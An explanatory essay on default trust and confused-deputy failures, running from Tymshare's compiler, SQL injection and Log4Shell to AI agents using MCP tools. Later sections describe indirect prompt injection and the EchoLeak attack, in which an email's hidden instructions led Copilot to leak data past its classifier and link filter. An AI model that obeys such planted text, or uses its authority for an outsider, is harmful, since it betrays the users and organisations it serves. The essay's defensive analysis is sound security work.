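# Default trust in inputs and components: how it fails, from the confused deputy to AI agent tools

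## What default trust is, and where an agent relies on it

Default trust means accepting an input, a caller or a component as legitimate unless someone has configured a check. It is common in computing. Most programs open the file at an expected location without checking who put it there. A server on an office network may answer any machine that can reach it. A developer who installs a package from a public registry usually runs its code without reading it. This works as long as everyone involved is honest. An attacker who supplies the file, sends the request or publishes the package gets whatever the software would have given a legitimate party. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as paying a refund, and other software carries them out. Agents have the same weakness, in some of the same places as older software and in several new ones.

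No system can check everything, so trust is not itself a fault, but it matters whether anybody decided on it. Suppose a company picks a payment library, has an engineer read the code, fixes the version and records who approved it. A competitor may run identical code only because another package installed it, without anyone there knowing. Only the first company decided to trust the library, so only it can give a reason for that trust, set a limit to it and notice when the reason no longer holds. Some cases are less clear. A person who clicks "allow" on a dialog without understanding it has decided something, though it is hard to say what. A decision that was sound when it was made can also stop being sound as conditions change.

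### Three principles from 1975

The standard case against default trust dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing the mechanisms that control access to stored information. The principles that bear most directly on default trust are fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and least privilege.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless it has identified a condition for granting it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency. The reason for the rule is that people are more likely to report being wrongly refused than being wrongly admitted. If a club admits people from a guest list and the clerk forgets a name, the guest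 complains and the clerk corrects the list. If the club instead keeps a list of banned people and the clerk forgets a name, the banned person walks in and nobody reports the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that software behaves the same way. A faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse it, which users report quickly, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in.

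Complete mediation requires a check of authority at every access to every object. A hotel porter who checked a guest's booking on Monday and has waved him through ever since violates this rule, because the guest may have checked out on Wednesday. Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They also concluded that the system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, a requirement that is very awkward for language models.

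Least privilege means that each program and each user works with only the privileges the job needs. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but cannot print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. This limit also keeps the agent from releasing the list by mistake or because someone tricked him.

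Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. They saw a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, which the designer should either account for or show to be unimportant. It is fair to hold default trust to the same standard.

### A support agent and the parties around it

For example, an online shop might run a support agent. Customers write tickets, and a staff member asks the agent to handle them. The agent has three tools. `read_ticket` returns the text of a ticket, `lookup_customer` returns a customer's record and orders, and `issue_refund` sends money back.

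A principal is a person, program or organisation on whose behalf someone or something acts. Here the principals are the shop and the member of staff. Authority is what a program is able and permitted to do, and this agent's authority includes refunding any order in the shop. The customer who wrote the ticket may well deserve a refund, but has no authority to issue one.

An agent's model only produces text. The agent harness is the software that builds the model's context (everything the model receives as input), executes its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request, normally produced by the model, that names a tool and its arguments. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model takes in the context and proposes an action, the action executes, and the harness adds the result to the context for the next step. Because each step depends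 on the last result, nobody can write down the sequence of calls in advance. In an ordinary web application, a programmer wrote the path from the refund button to the payment system and could put a check on it, whereas an agent's path forms while the program runs, partly from text that strangers wrote.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties who should not automatically trust each other. One lies between the shop's ticket system and the model's context, and another between the model's output and the refund tool. Muruaga draws these boundaries strictly, treating retrieved documents, tool results, messages from other agents, the model's own output and all natural-language instructions, including the user's, as untrusted. Permission comes only from signed records that infrastructure outside the model keeps. Muruaga judges that most deployments use a weaker control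 that relies on the model's instructions, such as telling it to ask before deleting.

That weaker arrangement fails when the model takes its instructions from the wrong party. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a way around authorization, in which outside content gains the authority of the human user. The paper traces the problem to the dual role of the tool endpoint, the system at the far end of a call. The agent needs permission to read the shop's ticket system, for example, but that system also supplies text from people the shop has never met. An agent that acts on such text becomes a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for a party who lacks that authority, as in Norm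 Hardy's account of a compiler.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that originated at the AI company Anthropic in late 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes MCP's parts. The host is the AI application, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools and data, either on the same machine or over the internet. The host keeps the full conversation, and no server is supposed to be able to inspect another.

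The host is also responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. MCP is a message format, so it cannot make an application show a dialog. The previous revision of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* said that the protocol itself could not enforce its security principles and left them to implementers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which contains the current rules on tools, says that servers must validate inputs, control access and sanitize outputs. It says that clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending them and validate results before the model receives them. In such standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which an implementer may set aside for good reason. A client can therefore conform to the protocol and still pay refunds without asking the user to confirm.

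The July 2026 revision also removed the opening handshake and the sessions that tied a client to a server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now stands alone, with credentials tied to the request rather than the connection. This suits complete mediation because a server can check each call afresh, although it must still be built to do so.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the shop's agent uses MCP and receives an ordinary request. While handling it, the software may accept something unchecked at seven points, shown in italics below.

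When the harness starts in a project's folder, it reads *the project's configuration* before receiving any request. This file lists the servers to start and contains standing instructions for the model. If the harness trusts the file because it is in that folder, anyone who can change files in the project can choose the servers and write the instructions.

The configuration names a server that the shop's developers built on a package from a public registry. When the host launches the server, the package's code runs with the rights of the account that started it. Whoever controls the package's next version can decide what code runs with those rights.

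The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the three tool definitions. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal template for the arguments. The harness puts the descriptions into the model's context so that the model can choose a tool. The server's author wrote that text, and the model receives it alongside the shop's own instructions. The list may also change later. In the message flow on the Model Context Protocol's tools page, the client then fetches the new list without new approval from a person.

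Now the staff member types a request to deal with ticket 4127. The harness assembles the context from the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, *the message history* and the new request. The model does not remember earlier turns, so the harness resends them each time, labelling each message with its author. If the harness accepts the stored history without checking it, someone who can write to that history can insert an approval that the user never gave.

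The model produces a call to `read_ticket`, the client passes it on, and the server returns the ticket text, in which a customer says a kettle arrived broken and asks for the €40 back on order 88213. The harness appends the text to the model's context. This ticket is honest, but it could just as easily have contained an instruction to the model. The MCP rules require servers to sanitize tool outputs, but they include no method for telling an instruction from a complaint when both are in plain English.

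The model next calls `lookup_customer`, and the record confirms the order, the price and the delivery. Then the model produces the call that moves money. Without the accompanying metadata it looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "88213", "amount": 40 }
  }
}
```

*The arguments* fit the schema, which requires a piece of text and a number, but so would an amount of 4,000. The metadata that MCP requires with each request covers the protocol version, the client application and the features it supports. It doesn't record that the order number came from a customer's letter and the price from the shop's database. To catch a wrong order, the server has to look it up itself. According to the MCP guidance on tools, an identifier that a server hands out to keep track of, say, a shopping basket is "a name, not a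 capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization against it on every call. (In the older security sense used here, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorizes its use. MCP also uses the word for any feature that a client or server declares.) The server should treat an order number the same way.

*The access token* is a string sent with the request that the server accepts as proof of permission. A server may check only that the token is genuine, but a genuine token may have been issued for another service. A token that identifies the agent also does not establish that the staff member it is acting for may refund this order. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may take a particular action. MCP's rules on this have changed over time,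 and the July 2026 revision tightened them again.

The server pays the refund and returns a confirmation. The harness appends the confirmation to the context, and the model reports that the customer has the €40. Nothing went wrong at any of the seven points, and on most days nothing will, which is a large part of why such gaps last. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access, so it does not reveal the paths that would allow such access.

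### Why the checks are missing

Carelessness explains some missing checks, but many were hardly needed when the code was new, because early users tend to know each other or be the same person. MCP started out on a developer's own machine, and when one person runs both the client and the server, there is hardly a second party to authenticate. In TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, MCP contributor Nate Barbettini says the early design drew heavily on the Language Server Protocol, which connects code editors to programming-language tools and only makes sense locally. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* describes the first version as ideal for one client talking to one server on a local machine.

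Checks also slow adoption, because every credential to configure and every dialog to answer gives a developer a reason to try something else. The first design principle in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture is that servers should be "extremely easy to build". *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts downloads of the protocol's main development kits at close to half a billion a month. Downloads are a poor count of users, however, and nobody has measured how much of the growth came from servers being easy to build. Some of those servers went onto the network with no checks at all. Forkast reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 exposed MCP servers without authentication or encryption, but without a figure for how many servers it examined, we can't tell how common this is.

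Default trust that does little harm at first can become dangerous when a system gains users or tools. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) describes a demonstration server with a single tool that adds items to a shopping cart. With one user on one machine, the server needs no protection. When a dozen agents working for different people use it, it needs tokens that keep one user's agent out of another user's cart. The shop's agent could become unsafe even without new users. Suppose its developers first released it with only `read_ticket`, to summarize complaints. A hostile ticket could then produce a bad summary, which staff would probably have shrugged off. A year later, somebody adds `issue_refund`. Nobody reviews the code that reads tickets, because it has not changed, but the text it returns now reaches a model that can pay out money.

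## The confused deputy: authority used for the wrong party

### The Tymshare compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy calls his account a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier, with inessential details changed. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was the file FORT in the directory SYSX. A customer who ran it could also name a file to receive its debugging output.

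Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. The compiler ran with the rights of the customer who started it, and an ordinary customer could not write in SYSX. The staff therefore gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a home files license and BILL was in the compiler's home directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

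The customer could not have opened BILL himself. The compiler had no need to open it but could, because the licence it needed for STAT covered the whole directory. When the customer gave BILL as a file name, the compiler used its own authority to open the file, and the system did not check whether that authority was meant for a file the customer had named.

### Why the obvious repairs fail

The compiler could have refused any output name outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused names in SYSX, but according to Hardy, the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some people with proper access to the directory might want their output there. A rule against BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. A list of forbidden files would have had the same weakness as the club's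 list of banned people, because somebody would have had to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file arrived.

Tymshare also tried to handle such cases in the operating system's rules for opening files. Each clause that let programs open files in a new situation created security holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke programs that people were using legitimately. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

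A narrower licence, in line with least privilege, would have reduced the damage without removing the confusion. Had the staff allowed the compiler to write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy warns readers who want to solve the problem without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. He also leaves them the exercise of showing that access lists (lists attached to each file of who may use it) do not help. They fail because the list on STAT has to include the compiler, and it can't distinguish the compiler writing statistics from the compiler writing wherever a customer has told it to.

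Tymshare's repair was a new system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler state whose authority it was using. The compiler could ask to open the debugging file with only the customer's authority, and the system would refuse if the customer had named BILL as that file. This worked for the compiler, but some other programs needed to switch among more than two authorities. Things other than files also needed permission, and the changes spread through the system.

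Hardy insists that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the home files license, even though that code hadn't changed. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file. A review of only the changed code misses this kind of problem. For example, when a support agent gains a refund tool, such a review would skip the old code that reads tickets.

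### Joining the name to the permission

The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro call such authority ambient, meaning that a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves if the person in front is worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests a file by name, without presenting a credential for it, and whether the request succeeds depends on who is running the program.

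A capability combines a name with the permission to use what it names. In Hardy's solution, the compiler starts with a capability for STAT and uses it only for statistics. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. A customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for it to give the compiler.

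The difference resembles two ways of using a courier. If the courier carries the building's master key, a customer can have him leave a parcel in any locker, whoever owns it. If the customer must instead hand over the key to his own locker, he can't send the courier to anyone else's.

Ordinary Unix systems already do something close to this. When a user tells the command shell to send a program's output to a file, the shell opens the file with the user's rights and gives the program a file descriptor, which is an open connection to the file. The program can write through the descriptor without knowing the file's name. Miller and colleagues regard file descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities, though Unix has different rules for how programs pass them to each other.

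Hardy says capabilities also made systems simpler, and usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because they replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he was the senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities. His argument about the compiler doesn't depend on this claim.

### Browsers that lend out a login

Web browsers have had a similar problem. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example also has a web page for refunds, and an employee has logged in to it. The shop's server has given her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the server can recognize her. In another tab, she opens a page written by an attacker. That page makes her browser submit a form to the shop's refund address, with an order number the attacker chose.

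Browsers traditionally attached the shop's cookie to such a request because they selected cookies by the request's destination, regardless of which page had caused it. The shop's server received a genuine cookie and paid the refund, although the attacker never saw the cookie. The attacker's page named the action, as the customer named BILL, and the browser added the authority. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, and *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) lists it among the prevalent confused-deputy attacks.

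For a long time, developers had to protect each website individually, and a site was unprotected if its developers had never heard of the attack. The usual method was to place an unguessable value in the site's own forms and reject any submission without it. The attacker's page can't read the shop's form, so it can't include the value in its request. Like a capability, the value travels with the particular request and shows that the request started from the site's own form.

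A cookie's SameSite setting lets a server control when the browser sends it. Under "Strict", the browser sends the cookie only with requests that start on the same site. Under "Lax", the browser also sends it when the user follows an ordinary link from another site, but not when another site submits a form of the kind normally used to change data. Under "None", the browser sends it regardless of which site started the request. Browsers used to treat cookies without the setting as "None", but in 2020 Google's Chrome began treating them as "Lax", so a site must now explicitly choose "None" if it wants Chrome to send its cookies with other sites' requests.

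"Lax" leaves some gaps. If following a link is enough to trigger a refund, the attacker can supply the link. Browsers also usually treat all the subdomains of a company's web address as one site, so an attacker who controls a forgotten subdomain of the shop can still send requests that carry the cookie.

### Cloud vendors that serve many customers

Companies often let an outside vendor into their cloud accounts, for example to look for wasted spending. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions that someone else can take on temporarily. The customer then allows the vendor's account to use the role and gives the vendor the role's name. The vendor can enter the account of every customer that has done this.

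An attacker can sign up with the same vendor and enter the name of another customer's role as if it were his own. Role names are not secret, and some are easy to guess. The vendor requests access to that role, and AWS grants it because the other customer has authorized the vendor. The vendor then shows the attacker a report on the other customer's account.

The remedy is a unique external identifier that the vendor assigns to each customer and includes whenever it requests access on that customer's behalf. The honest customer adds a condition to the role that admits the vendor only with that customer's identifier. When the attacker enters the victim's role name, the vendor sends the attacker's identifier and AWS refuses access. This resembles Tymshare's hats, since the vendor now states whose authority it is using, but it scales better because every hat is of the same kind, one for each customer.

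The identifier doesn't have to be secret, but the vendor has to choose it and look it up from its own record of who is logged in. If customers could enter their own, an attacker could enter the victim's. The customer also has to add the condition to the role, because a role that trusts the vendor works without one. An MCP server that passes many users' requests to another company's service can be vulnerable to a related attack.

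### A formal condition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition for AI agents. They represent permissions as a set $R$ of pairs, in which $(a, b)$ means that $a$ may access $b$. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it carries out an action that accesses a target and

$$(\text{user}, \text{target}) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{target}) \in R.$$

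The agent uses its own access to act on a target for a user who has no right to that target. In the paper's example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent can open the database for administrative work, so it shows the salaries.

The same problem arises in the shop when a trainee who has a login but no permission to issue refunds asks the agent to refund order 88213. The agent does so using its own right to refund any order. The fix is for the agent to act with the trainee's permissions instead. Software can enforce this without interpreting any language, by looking up whether this user may refund this order. But it needs to know who the user is, so a token that identifies only the agent isn't enough.

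Siu and colleagues assume that the person giving the command has logged in but lacks permission. The hostile ticket doesn't fit this assumption, because the customer who wrote it never gave the agent a command. The command came from a member of staff who is allowed to issue refunds, so the pair (user, target) is in $R$ and the condition does not hold. If the ticket causes the model to refund the wrong order, a check of her permissions will pass. Siu and colleagues class this as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an action that follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and does not serve the user's task. In Hardy's broader sense, the agent is a confused deputy in both the trainee's case and this one, but a permission check alone addresses only the trainee's.

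Even the salary case fits the paper's larger framework awkwardly. Siu and colleagues describe it as a failure of source authorization, the requirement that commands come from authenticated sources. But the employee has logged in, so he passes that test as it appears in the paper's combined formula. The formula can still reject the query through a separate clause, which requires that whoever supplied a tool's arguments be allowed to send data to that tool. This works only if the software traces the query to the employee rather than to the agent that worded it. Siu and colleagues do not claim to have built such tracing. They call identifying which input caused a model's action an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their framework also covers only one agent working for one user at a time.

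### Meta's account-recovery assistant

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a large case of this kind. An AI-assisted tool let people locked out of their Instagram accounts request a password reset link by email. The system was supposed to check that the email address belonged to the account, but did not. Anyone could name someone else's account, give their own address and receive the link.

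Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the links the tool had generated. It promised to repair the check before bringing the tool back. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and put the number of people affected at 20,225. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* notes that the true number may be smaller, because some account owners may have reset their own passwords. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and the Space Force's chief master sergeant briefly showed pro-Iranian images.

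The intruder had no right to reset the victim's password, but the tool could reset it and acted on the intruder's request. This matches the formal condition, except that the intruder had not logged in as anyone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats another site's description of the incident as a textbook confused deputy and also calls it a prompt injection. The second label is doubtful because, by Meta's account, the tool worked as intended and the fault lay in a separate code path that should have compared the addresses. If so, the intruder did not need to manipulate the model, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, and no independent examination of the code is public. But even a model that attackers could easily mislead would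 have done little harm here if the code that sent the links had checked the address.

The sources also disagree about two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. The Decoder reports the attackers bypassed it entirely. Meta says they could log in only to accounts whose owners had not enabled it. Meta's letter is the better evidence, since it is a formal notice from the company that holds the records to a state official.

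### What capabilities prevent

Few mainstream systems were built around capabilities, and Miller and colleagues blame this partly on three misconceptions. One is that capabilities and access lists are equivalent. Textbooks often draw permissions as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access list stores a column and a capability system stores a row, so the two seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues object that the table leaves out how a program refers to a file. With access lists, programs need a separate system of names, so a program can name a file that it isn't allowed to use. With capabilities of the kind Hardy had in mind, a program can't refer to a file without having the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority".

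Capabilities can be revoked, contrary to another misconception the paper addresses. In its example, Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, and each of them may be a program. Alice gives Bob a capability for an intermediary that forwards his messages to Carol, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. Once she turns it off, Bob still holds his capability but can no longer use it to reach Carol. If he has passed it on to Ted, Ted loses access too. A shop could use the same arrangement to give an agent access to refunds for one afternoon.

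In the systems the paper describes, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already holds one for reaching Bob. An administrator can therefore isolate a group of programs by giving them no connection to the outside. This limit contradicts the remaining misconception, that capabilities spread without control because any holder can copy them to anyone.

Miller and colleagues argue that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a program that nobody can confuse, but doesn't guarantee it. A caretaker who tries every key on his ring at a locked door can still open the wrong door for a stranger, so he has to remember what each key is for. They make a stronger claim about systems where naming a resource is inseparable from having the authority to use it. In those systems, they say, the case where someone names a resource he may not use "simply cannot occur".

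Rajani and colleagues tested the idea mathematically, in a small programming language they designed for the purpose. They proved that access lists differ from capabilities with this property, because access lists permit some programs that these capabilities stop. For example, a program may store a reference to a file it has no right to write to. An access list blocks the program only if it later tries to write to the file, while the capability system prevents it from obtaining the reference at all.

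To prove anything about confused deputies, they first needed a definition. They model a program as a series of steps that different parties carry out, with a gap into which an attacker may put any code. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if every sensitive location passes at least one of two tests:

- its final content is the same whatever the attacker does, or
- the attacker could have written that content there directly.

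With ordinary access control, the compiler fails both tests for the billing file, because changing the source program changes the file's contents and the customer can't write there himself. With capabilities, the compiler passes, because an attacker can give it a reference only to something he is already allowed to write to.

Other programs fail even with capabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the deputy holds its own capability for a protected location and copies into it a value that the attacker controls. The attacker chooses what the deputy writes but not where. The paper compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a website corrupts the database behind it. In another example, the attacker sets a true-or-false value, and the deputy writes 41 or 42 to the protected location depending on that value. The attacker therefore decides which number is written without supplying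 the number or the location. In a third example, a location open to the attacker already contains a reference to something protected. The attacker leaves the reference in place and supplies the data that the deputy will write through it.

In all three, the deputy already has the capability that it misuses, so restricting which capabilities the attacker can pass along does not prevent the misuse. Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation. They prove that capabilities prevent every attack in their model only if privileged code never holds a reference to a sensitive location that the attacker has no authority to write to. They say this restriction makes the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". Hardy's repaired compiler would violate it, because the compiler holds a capability for STAT and customers influence the statistics by choosing what to compile.

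Some outside influence on a deputy is harmless and intended, so the definition has to allow it. The authors let a programmer mark a step as endorsed, meaning that the deputy acts on outside influence on purpose. Their example is a compiler that charges by the job. The customer affects the bill by submitting a longer program, but the compiler calculates the amount. The definition then excludes the endorsed step, so the proof doesn't show that the programmer was right to endorse it.

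This is a serious limit for a support agent, because customers are supposed to influence refunds. As in the example with 41 and 42, almost everything the agent does involves reading a stranger's text and then making a decision. Rajani and colleagues prove that tracking the provenance of every value and every decision prevents all the attacks in their model, though it also stops some harmless programs.

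Capabilities would still help the shop. At present, the order number in the agent's call is only a name, like (SYSX)BILL. Suppose instead that when the staff member opens ticket 4127, the ticket system finds the customer's order in its own records and gives the agent a capability to refund that order once, up to the €40 the customer paid. If the ticket contained instructions to refund somebody else's order or pay out €4,000, the agent could not carry them out, because it would hold no capability for either. The model would still have to decide whether this customer should get the €40, with little evidence besides the ticket.

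## Data that is read as instructions

The text of ticket 4127 reaches the model through the same channel as the shop's instructions, so the model has to tell them apart by their wording. Engineers have often built systems this way because one channel is cheaper and more flexible than two. The drawback is that anyone allowed to send data through the channel can send something that looks like a command. This can give an outsider more control than Tymshare's customer had, because the outsider may be able to write the whole command and not just choose a file name.

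### Tones on a telephone line

From the 1950s, AT&T's long-distance exchanges in the United States set up calls by sending each other tones along the circuits that carried callers' voices. An idle circuit carried a steady tone of 2,600 hertz. When the tone stopped, the exchange at the far end got ready for a number, which arrived as a series of paired tones. This meant AT&T needed no separate signalling lines, but its equipment treated any tone of the right pitch as coming from another exchange.

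In the 1960s, hobbyists learned to make the tones themselves, partly from descriptions that AT&T's engineers had published. A caller dialled a free number, and his local exchange recorded a free call. He then played 2,600 hertz into the telephone. The equipment at the far end of the long-distance circuit dropped the call, as it would have if he had hung up. His local exchange, which monitored his line electrically rather than by tone, kept the circuit open. When he stopped the tone, the far exchange waited for a new number. He played one with a homemade tone generator, known as a blue box, and the far exchange connected him, while his local exchange still recorded the call as free.

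Speech can contain 2,600 hertz, so AT&T's engineers designed their receivers to ignore the tone when other speech frequencies came with it. This kept people from accidentally cutting themselves off in mid-sentence, but it didn't stop a caller who deliberately played the pure tone.

AT&T began moving the signals onto separate data links between exchanges in 1976, and telephone companies elsewhere later did the same using an international standard, Signalling System No. 7. A caller could still whistle at 2,600 hertz, but only the person at the other end would hear it. Exchanges still trusted whatever arrived over the new links, which caused other problems, but callers could not reach those links from a telephone.

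### SQL injection

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. A programmer might build the command by joining three pieces of text: the start of the query up to and including an opening quotation mark, whatever the person typed, and a closing quotation mark. The database receives one string and uses the quotation marks to find where the data begins and ends.

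A search for O'Brien breaks this because the apostrophe is also SQL's quotation mark. The data ends after the O, and the database tries to read the rest as SQL and reports an error. If an attacker puts valid SQL after the apostrophe, the database executes it with the website's rights. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C notes that one innocent field on a web page can expose an entire database this way. In 2015 an attacker used SQL injection on three old web pages of the British telecoms company TalkTalk and took the personal data of 156,959 customers. TalkTalk had acquired the pages with another company and, according to the UK's Information Commissioner, did not know they were still online.

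Programmers can neutralize apostrophes before building the command, but they have to remember to do so every time. A parameterized query removes the need:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The database parses this text without the surname and determines which table to read and what comparison to make. The surname arrives separately, as a value to put in the gap, and the database never parses it as SQL. If somebody enters a command, the database looks for a customer whose surname is that text and finds none.

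The gap can hold only a value, so if the site lets people choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to offer a fixed list of columns. A parameterized query guarantees that no surname can change the command, but it doesn't check whether the person searching may see O'Brien's orders. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. But in 2023 the criminal group Clop used it against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations.

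### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events in a log. Its lookup feature replaced certain expressions in text with values. For example, it replaced `${java:version}` with the version of Java in use. This was useful in configuration files, which administrators write. But Log4j also carried out lookups in the messages it recorded, which often contain text from strangers, such as the name someone typed in a failed login.

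In 2013 the library gained a lookup that could fetch an object from a directory server. The expression could name any server on the internet, and the reply could make Java load and run code from that server. An attacker could take over a machine just by getting a suitable expression into its log. In the game Minecraft, typing it into the chat was enough. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public in December 2021, and attackers were soon trying to exploit it across the internet.

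Log4j let a programmer write a message with a placeholder and pass the user's name separately, which resembled a parameterized query. This gave no protection, because the library filled in the placeholder before searching the finished message for lookups. The data has to stay separate from the message until both reach the final component that interprets the text.

The first fix, version 2.15.0, turned off lookups in messages by default, but attackers could still exploit some configurations. Version 2.16.0 disabled the directory feature by default and removed lookups from messages altogether, so Log4j recorded text from outsiders without interpreting it.

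### Why a model has no parameterized query

The model's context, with the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket in it, is one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From this the model computes

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t),$$

the probability of each possible next token $x_{t+1}$ given all the tokens so far. The harness adds one token to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer or tool call is complete. A database handles the command and the surname by different rules. The model's calculation has no separate place for instructions, and any earlier token can affect the result.

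Harnesses do label the parts, with one marker before the user's turn and another before the result of a tool call. The markers can be special tokens that ordinary typing never produces, so a customer can't forge one in a ticket. But a marker is still just another token in the sequence. Developers train the model on many examples in which it follows the text after one marker and only reads the text after another, and it usually behaves that way afterwards. Nothing outside the model enforces the difference. Even if a model had separate inputs for instructions and content, both would have to influence its answer, and training would still determine how.

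Separating data from instructions is also difficult because an agent's work can require it to act on what it reads. A customer's complaint is supposed to change what the agent does, whereas a surname never needs to change a query. If a staff member tells an assistant to read her manager's email and do what he asks, she wants it to follow the instructions in the email. An assistant that ignored every request in the material it read would be safe from injection but couldn't do this job.

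*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls a system's failure to separate control directives from content "instruction boundary collapse". Tool poisoning works because tool descriptions enter the same sequence as those directives.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the typical attacker was a user trying to subvert a chatbot he was talking to. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an outsider could also attack, by putting instructions in web pages or emails that an application is likely to retrieve for a model. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. In one of their tests, text invisible to human visitors on a web page influenced Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page in the browser's sidebar. The attacker might not have to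 script every step, because the model could work out some of them from a stated goal.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. A ticket that causes the shop's agent to refund the wrong order need not contain a request that a safety rule forbids, since issuing refunds is the agent's job. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore won't necessarily make it refuse this one.

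### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal information through it by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email contained instructions worded as an ordinary business request. It sat in an employee's inbox until the employee asked Copilot about something else and Copilot's search retrieved it along with internal documents. The instructions led the model to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

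Microsoft had several defences, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email's wording did not trigger it. A filter removed outside links from answers, but missed one way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved addresses, but it allowed one of Microsoft's own services, which would fetch other addresses on request. That service was an ordinary confused deputy. The classifier and the filter resembled AT&T's guard against speech because they relied on the form of the text, which the attacker could change.

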